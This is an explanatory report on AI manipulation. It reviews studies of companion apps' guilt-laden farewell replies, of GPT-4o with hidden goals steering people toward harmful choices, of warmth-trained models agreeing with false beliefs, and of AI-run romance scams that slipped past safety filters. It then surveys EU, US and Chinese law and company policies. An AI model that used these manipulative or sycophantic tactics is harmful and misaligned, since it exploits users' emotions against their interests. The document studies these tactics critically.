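The researchers had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers then marked the replies they considered manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper reports an average of 37.4%, which leaves out Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

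The audit found no manipulative replies from Flourish, which suggests that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Why the other apps produced such replies is unknown. A company may have written them into its chatbot's instructions, or training may have favoured them without anyone noticing. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters themselves. The most common category, "premature exit", includes lines such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without manipulating anyone, so a stricter definition of manipulation would have produced a lower count.

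An experiment with 1,161 people then measured the effects of such replies. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, received one of six replies and could leave whenever they liked.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
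| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper's headline claim that these replies increased engagement by "up to 14×" holds for the number of messages, but the most effective reply increased time spent about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Even the sixfold figure may exaggerate the effect of manipulation, because "I want to say one more thing" invites a response and a neutral goodbye does not. An honest question, such as whether the user would like a reminder tomorrow, would have been a fairer comparison.

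Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once more. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. This resembles the pressure that some philosophers count as manipulation, because people who wanted to leave found it awkward to do so. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

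Losing a minute matters little to one person, but the time adds up across a company's users. Suppose that 15% of 100,000 conversations include a farewell, that 37% of those farewells get a manipulative reply, and that the five kinds of manipulative reply are equally common. The 5,550 manipulative replies would add about 44 seconds each on average, or about 68 hours in total.

Some of these replies also carry a risk for the company. De Freitas and colleagues asked people to judge a fictional app's replies, and people reacted most strongly when the app pretended to grab the user's arm. On 100-point scales, this reply raised their intention to quit the app from 46 to 74, their intention to criticise it to others from 35 to 67, and their belief that the company deserved a lawsuit from 17 to 37. The hint posed no clear risk to the company.

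### Hidden goals without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a model needs instructions on how to manipulate people. They gave 233 people imaginary financial problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist or a plan that amounted to self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after at least ten exchanges with GPT-4o.

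One version of the model tried to help participants. Another had a hidden goal and earned 100 points for getting the participant to favour a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. On emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful version, 42.3% with the hidden goal and 41.5% with the hidden goal and the list. On financial problems, the rates were about 62% with the hidden goal and 60% with the hidden goal and the list. The paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8% for the helpful version on financial problems, but either figure is far below the rates for the other two versions.

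The list of tactics added little, and on financial problems it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. On those problems, 29% of participants whose model had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose model had only the hidden goal. On emotional problems, fewer than 10% did so in either group. Most participants in every group thought the model had been helpful.

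Sabour and colleagues tested what a list of tactics adds to a chatbot's reasoning about the user, not what the reasoning itself adds. Both manipulative versions were instructed to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, and all three versions had the participant's personality scores. The results therefore don't show that knowledge of the user is unnecessary. The study also excluded people with mental or physical health conditions for ethical reasons, and it used other people's imaginary quarrels, in which it is easier to give up a good option than in one's own.

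*The Hidden Puppet Master*, also from March 2026, reports a larger experiment in which 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or getting them to spend money. In others it had a hidden aim of benefiting the user, or no hidden aim. Some versions also had a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support".

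The researchers then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation or dishonesty to the transcripts. Nearly all of the scores had almost no correlation (between −0.05 and 0.04) with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better. Given the transcript and the person's first rating, four models made predictions that correlated with the real changes at between 0.38 and 0.46. The predictions were still rough, as the best model's typical error was 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change every time. Some of the success may have come from the first rating, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores noticeably helped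 only one of the four models, which fits the small benefit of personality profiles in most persuasion research.

### Warmth and trust

Some influence involves no recognisable tactic. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the message expressed sadness. In an announcement of the published study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) reported a 40% overall increase in agreement with false beliefs. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example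 of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response".

Here the models adapt to a user's emotional state without a hidden goal. Nobody trained them to mislead sad people, and a company might choose a warm tone out of kindness. This is not manipulation on accounts that require an intention, and none of DeepMind's eight cues describes it. But a sad user who asks about a symptom could come away with a false belief that a colder model would have corrected. The experiments didn't measure whether anyone believed what the models said, so they are evidence about propensity rather than efficacy.

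Fraud can also begin with warmth. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations that cultivate a friendship or romance by text before asking for an investment. Workers screen targets for money and for susceptibility, including loneliness, then spend weeks building trust. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did this preparatory work, and more senior staff then took the money. Some operations already use language models.

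To test whether an AI could build trust, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text with two partners for a week. Participants believed both were human, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner. News reports in 2026 that an AI had won more trust than a person rest on this experiment. The difference in compliance is only about six people, and a more charming human partner might have changed the result. The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass as a friend for a week, but only weak evidence that models are generally better at this than people.

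The same researchers ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them. Filters that screen for threats, hate or sexual content would not catch a message asking how someone's day went.

### Whether a list of tactics can identify manipulation

The scam conversations illustrate the main weakness of lists. The purpose of a friendly message determines whether it is manipulative, and that purpose is often not in the text. The truthful renewal offer that reaches a lonely user at one in the morning would also score zero on all eight of DeepMind's cues, as would a chatbot that mentioned only the true facts that favoured its maker.

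Lists of manipulative cues can also include statements that aren't manipulative. DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear requires exaggeration or invention, so a truthful warning about smoking does not qualify. Its definition of an appeal to guilt has no such requirement, so a chatbot that told a user he had hurt his sister by missing her wedding could count as using a manipulative cue, even if he had hurt her and wanted to know how to apologise. To apply either definition well, a judge has to know the facts of the situation as well as what the chatbot said.

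PUPPET, the classification of manipulation in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, is meant to cover more than wording. Under it, whether an influence is manipulative depends on how hidden it is, whether it exploits a weakness, and how closely it targets the individual. No single feature is decisive, much as in Cohen's cluster account. Whether the influence is wrong is a separate question that depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether they could reverse the decision, and how much power each side has. This fits the philosophical disputes better than a list of phrases does, but someone who has only a transcript cannot assess most of these factors.

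A list of tactics is still useful for narrower purposes. If a company runs the same test on two versions of a model and the share of replies with false deadlines rises from 1% to 6%, it should investigate what changed. De Freitas and colleagues could compare six apps because every app faced the same situation. A low score on such a test is evidence that a chatbot avoids the listed tactics, but it may still manipulate people in other ways.

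### AI judges and warnings for users

Researchers usually have a language model search for manipulative tactics because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of chatbot replies. Akbulut and colleagues tested the model they used on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. On a set of difficult cases, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time.

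Even a small error rate matters when the behaviour is rare. The figures for the clear examples imply that the judge found about 94% of the cues and wrongly flagged about 5% of the replies without one. If p is the true share of replies with cues, the measured share would be:

0.94p + 0.05(1 − p)

A measured 8.8% would then mean a true share of about 4%, while a measured 30.3% would mean about 28%. The judge probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary replies, because it flagged 1.9% of them in simulated conversations where Gemini was only helping someone decide. The difference between the two versions of Gemini is therefore reliable, but the exact rate for the version with only a secret goal is uncertain.

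Human judges are not a firm standard either. When experts relabelled some of the difficult cases, their agreement with the AI judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement with laypeople was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI judge had learned something closer to the experts' view. It is at least as much a sign that people disagree about what these cues look like in doubtful cases, which a better model could not fix.

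The same difficulty hinders tools that warn users during a conversation. The warnings tested in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* relied on the chatbot's own record of its tactics. The researchers had also tried to produce labels from the text alone. Two of them annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a similar scale). A language model's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

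In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version of the warning tool, most ignored a panel that listed every tactic so far, but they read short tags under individual messages and opened them for details. In the main experiment, people who saw warnings rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who did not.

That distrust was deserved, because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. The experiment did not test the warnings with an honest assistant, so it cannot show how false alarms would affect users. A tool that labelled sincere comfort as "emotional pressure" might drive a frightened user away from good advice. Such errors would probably be common at the accuracy researchers have achieved from text alone.

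## How laws and company rules define AI manipulation

Legislators, like researchers who count manipulative replies, have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Most laws ban manipulation only when it is combined with something easier to establish, such as serious harm, a false statement or a user who is a child.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the uses of AI that the Union bans outright. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. Point (a) concerns manipulation, and an authority that wants to apply it has to establish four things:

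1. Someone has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

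In the original proposal for the EU AI Act, the ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without these additions, the ban would have covered little, since subliminal messages probably have little effect.

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make a person easier to influence. One example is a system that plays background sounds to make users more anxious. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist,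 so the EU rejects the strict view that all manipulation is covert. Zaire, who understood why she kept seeing adverts for baby products, could therefore in principle rely on point (a).

The manipulation does not have to be intentional either. The European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from users' ratings, and cites Carroll and colleagues for the first. It makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The exception resembles Pepp and colleagues' distinction between accidental influence and influence that a system produces because that influence is effective, but it also depends on how careful the company was.

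The third condition comes from consumer law, where an authority asks how a practice would affect an average consumer and has to show only that the practice is likely to change a decision. For AI, the European Commission suggests considering the average member of the targeted group, or a particular individual if the system tailored its influence to that person. This flexibility is important for inferred emotional states because a message that would not affect the average customer may still affect the one whose mood the system has inferred.

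Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Relevant factors include its severity, duration and reversibility, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. However, the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. A company that tricks ten million people out of one euro each therefore seems to escape the ban, even though the total loss is ten million euros.

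These guidelines are not binding. As the European Commission acknowledges, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Whether grief and loneliness count

Point (b) of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The other conditions, including significant harm, are similar, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. People with these vulnerabilities therefore have stronger protection.

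The European Commission's guidelines do not count "grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person" as social or economic vulnerabilities, because they are not specific to a social or economic group. "Grievances" normally means complaints, but the same reasoning would presumably exclude grief, since anyone can be bereaved. The guidelines add that exploiting loneliness or grievances may still fall under point (a).

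The guidelines accept that temporary unemployment and excessive debt may count as specific situations, although both can pass, so being temporary is not what disqualifies loneliness. Suppose a man loses his job and spends his evenings talking to a chatbot. If the chatbot uses his lack of money to sell him a ruinous loan, point (b) may apply. If it exploits his loneliness to sell him the same loan, the authority has to use point (a) and show that his ability to decide was impaired. This difference is strange, because his loneliness might have affected his judgement more than his unemployment did.

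Point (b) still covers some lonely people because of their age or a disability. The guidelines mention that scammers may exploit the isolation of older people, and long-term depression might count as a disability. A healthy 40-year-old woman whose husband died last week qualifies on neither ground, so Article 5 protects her only if the stricter conditions of point (a) are met.

### Where the Commission separates persuasion from manipulation

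According to the European Commission's guidelines, persuasion is transparent, gives people accurate information and respects their ability to choose. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert, exploits weaknesses and often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense. Consent also matters, so a language course that uses subliminal techniques, for example, is not manipulative if learners know about the techniques and freely agree to them.

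One pair of the Commission's examples concerns inferred emotions. A system is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support, but manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions to offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission thus accepts that timing alone can make an offer manipulative, as the hidden-influence and carelessness accounts imply.

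Under the guidelines, Article 5 of the AI Act does not prohibit manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines' examples of harmless systems include a music service that infers listeners' moods to choose songs, an AI companion that uses emotional design to become more engaging without causing unhealthy dependence, and a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. A philosopher who thinks there is always some moral reason against manipulation, even if other reasons can outweigh it, could still object to the chatbot because the smokers may not have agreed to those techniques.

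The Commission's description of persuasion is too demanding because it requires the interests of both parties to align. A barrister who gives a jury honest arguments for her client is persuading them whether or not they benefit. The other features in the description, especially openness and accuracy, better explain how persuasion differs from manipulation.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

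Article 5 also bans, in point (f), AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies whether or not the system manipulates or harms anyone. The Act's preamble cites doubts about whether the technology works and the weak position of workers and students. The second reason would still apply if emotion recognition became accurate.

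The European Commission reads the ban as covering job applicants and people on probation, and does not accept an employer's wish to detect burnout as a medical reason for an exemption. A call centre may track its customers' anger through their voices, but not its employees'. Concluding that a newsreader is happy counts as emotion recognition, but noting that she smiled does not. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so a system in a lorry may warn the driver that he seems drowsy.

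The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which here means measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice, heartbeat and typing rhythm. The content of written text is not biometric. An employer would break the rule if its software inferred that a worker was upset from the speed of her typing, but not if it inferred this from the words she typed. The ban therefore leaves out much of what chatbots do, because their main evidence is often the words people write, which may also reveal more than the typing does.

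Outside work and education, biometric emotion recognition is legal, but the Act classifies it as high-risk, which carries extra duties. Article 5's rules on manipulation can still apply to it. The guidelines give billboards that adapt to people's emotions as an example of a use that point (f) does not prohibit.

### The position in December 2026

The EU amended Article 5 in 2026 without extending it to ordinary emotional targeting. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) described the changes as simplification that kept the law's main provisions. The changes also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that the bans took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider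 can break them unintentionally if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards. A similar test would suit software that learns to make customers feel guilty.

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). On 11 November, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it.

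The proposal would fill several gaps in Article 5. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the proposal would forbid any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The proposal would define vulnerability to include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, and loneliness might, but only if it were severe.

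The wording about misfortune comes from the existing directive, which treats deliberately exploiting such a misfortune as a sign of an aggressive practice. A salesman who visits a widow in the week of the funeral is therefore at risk under current law. But the rule requires the trader to be aware of the misfortune. Software that has learned which messages work at which hours may exploit grief even if no one at the company, and no part of the program, has identified it.

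Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye could then break consumer law even if it never asked them for money.

The rules on advertising are weaker. The proposal would ban adverts that use profiling to target people the trader knows to be children, or that use sensitive data such as health information. An inference that someone is depressed would probably count as health data, but an inference that they are lonely might not. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but that the article on advertising omits it. *The EU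 Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves users to do too much to protect themselves.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal law against manipulation as such. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. If a company targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the standard is a reasonable member of that group. This test covers a false deadline, but a true offer made to someone when she feels worst may not mislead her about anything.

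A practice is unfair under the same Act if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the Commission mentioned undue influence over very susceptible buyers, such as selling fake cures to seriously ill people. It also accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the unfairness test suits the small effects that researchers have measured better than the AI Act does. But it said that emotional harm alone will not usually be enough. A company could also argue that customers can avoid a late-night offer by refusing it, though one could reply that people cannot reasonably avoid an influence they do not know about.

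Some states regulate companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Operators must also suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are minors. An early version would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, but the legislature removed that requirement.

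Washington State went further in House Bill 2225, which passed in 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. Its examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment, and pretending to be lonely or hurt when the user wants to leave. The second closely matches the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. The rule doesn't protect adults who receive the same messages.

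China regulates human-like AI services more broadly. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It also barred them from making psychological control or dependence a design goal and from obstructing users who wanted to leave.

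The same Chinese draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they detected extreme emotions or addiction. The EU, by contrast, treats emotion recognition mainly as a risk. Following such a rule may help a provider notice sooner that a user is suicidal, but it also gives the provider the information it would need to exploit lonely users. Providers could guard against this by keeping these assessments away from the software that chooses offers and adverts.

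### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated, and that the law should protect at least part of it. He is cautious about making the whole right a legal one, since a general ban could be vague and cover too much. The law does not punish every lie or act of cruelty, and few people would want a court to decide whether one family member manipulated another into a visit. He would therefore start by forbidding particular practices that resemble theft. Some manipulators take people's money or time without their real consent, and he thinks the law should forbid this as it forbids taking things by force or fraud.

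This is why he accepts an approximate definition of manipulation, as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Philosophers can find counterexamples, such as open nagging, which involves no trick. But a legislator who wants to ban hidden subscription renewals only needs to know that they are clear cases of manipulation, and hard cases matter less if the law does not try to cover them.

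The proposed Digital Fairness Act combines the two approaches: it generally bans manipulative interfaces and lists designs that are always illegal. The European Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and would extend it to unfair practices that are not digital. But companies may treat the list as complete, and a late-night offer is harder to describe in a list than a false countdown.

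Sunstein's comparison of manipulation with theft works best when people lose something measurable. It is less helpful when a companion app slowly becomes a user's only confidant, because she may have wanted to spend her evenings that way at the time.

### What companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains one of the most detailed company definitions of manipulation. Claude may influence people by sharing evidence, giving arguments, or appealing to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude may not instruct it to manipulate users against their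 interests, for example through false urgency.

The relevance requirement would stop an assistant from using Nora's guilt about her sister to sell her a family plan. But a model can apply these rules only to the information it has. If a company's separate scheduling software prompts Claude to mention a subscription at one in the morning, the instruction may look ordinary to Claude, leaving it nothing to disclose.

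OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, focuses on whose aims a model serves. The assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by selectively leaving out facts. It should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. The Spec also forbids political content designed to manipulate particular individuals or groups, but allows general political persuasion. This distinction depends on targeting, though the experiments on political messages suggest that targeting adds little to a good generic argument.

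Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Since September 2025, it has included a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A chatbot that regularly made users feel guilty could stay far below the threshold.

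Policies on advertising affect emotional targeting more directly. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see, except in some places, including the EU. It excludes topics such as health, religion and sexual orientation. When OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to keep them separate from answers, not to sell conversations to advertisers, and not to show them near sensitive subjects such as mental health. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of adverts. Google has long barred advertisers from targeting people based on personal hardships, including bereavement.

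Most of these policies restrict topics rather than moods. A user who writes about a bad week at work may not mention her health, but her tone may reveal that she is miserable. A policy would have to exclude inferred moods explicitly, and the company would have to check that its software was not learning to infer the same moods from the time and length of her messages.

The table compares each rule with the philosophical account it most resembles.

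| Rule | Closest account | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, point (a) | Hidden influence and bypassing reason, plus harm | Manipulation that costs each person little |
| AI Act, point (b) | Playing on a weakness | Weaknesses that anyone can have, such as loneliness |
| US rule on deception | Trickery that causes a false belief | True statements that exploit a mood |
| Washington's rule on companions | Pressure, especially through guilt | Adults, and polite offers at a low point |
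| China's draft measures | Inducing mistakes and playing on dependence | A standard for what makes a decision unreasonable |
| Anthropic's constitution | Faulty emotions, with a disclosure test | Timing that a business controls outside the conversation |
| OpenAI's rule on agendas | Whose interest the influence serves | Harmful habits that serve no agenda |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | None, since it concerns capability and harm | Manipulation that does less than severe harm |

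### The late offer under EU law

The truthful renewal offer that a company timed for Nora's loneliness makes a useful test case. Suppose she lives in the EU.

Nora's case meets the first condition of point (a) because the company uses an AI system. It probably meets the second too, because the European Commission's example of manipulation is a system that secretly infers emotions to time its offers, though the offer to Nora contains no falsehood. Her case is slightly weaker than that example because the company does not offer her a more expensive product than it would have offered in the afternoon.

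An authority would find it harder to prove the third condition, that the timing appreciably impaired Nora's ability to make an informed decision. In the earlier figures, the late offer changed at most 20 decisions among 1,000 users. The authority could reply that it should examine Nora rather than the average user, because the system timed the offer for each person individually. The authority would then need evidence that she misjudged how many bad nights she would have.

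The fourth condition is almost certainly not met. If her mood misled her, she lost $80. Even if the company did this to a million users like her and 20,000 of them lost $80 each, the $1.6 million total would not make any single loss significant. Point (b) does not apply either, because loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation. The late offer is therefore probably manipulation in the Commission's sense but legal under the AI Act.

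The result could change if the assistant used the same timing to sell Nora a $9,000 course that promised to cure loneliness, and she borrowed the money to buy it. The harm would then probably be significant, and the promise might also be deceptive. Since the timing is the same in both cases, whether Article 5 applies depends on the size of the loss.

Consumer law has no such threshold. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, an authority could argue that the company operated its interface manipulatively, without showing that Nora lost much. The company would reply that the screen was clear, the price was accurate and she could have said no.
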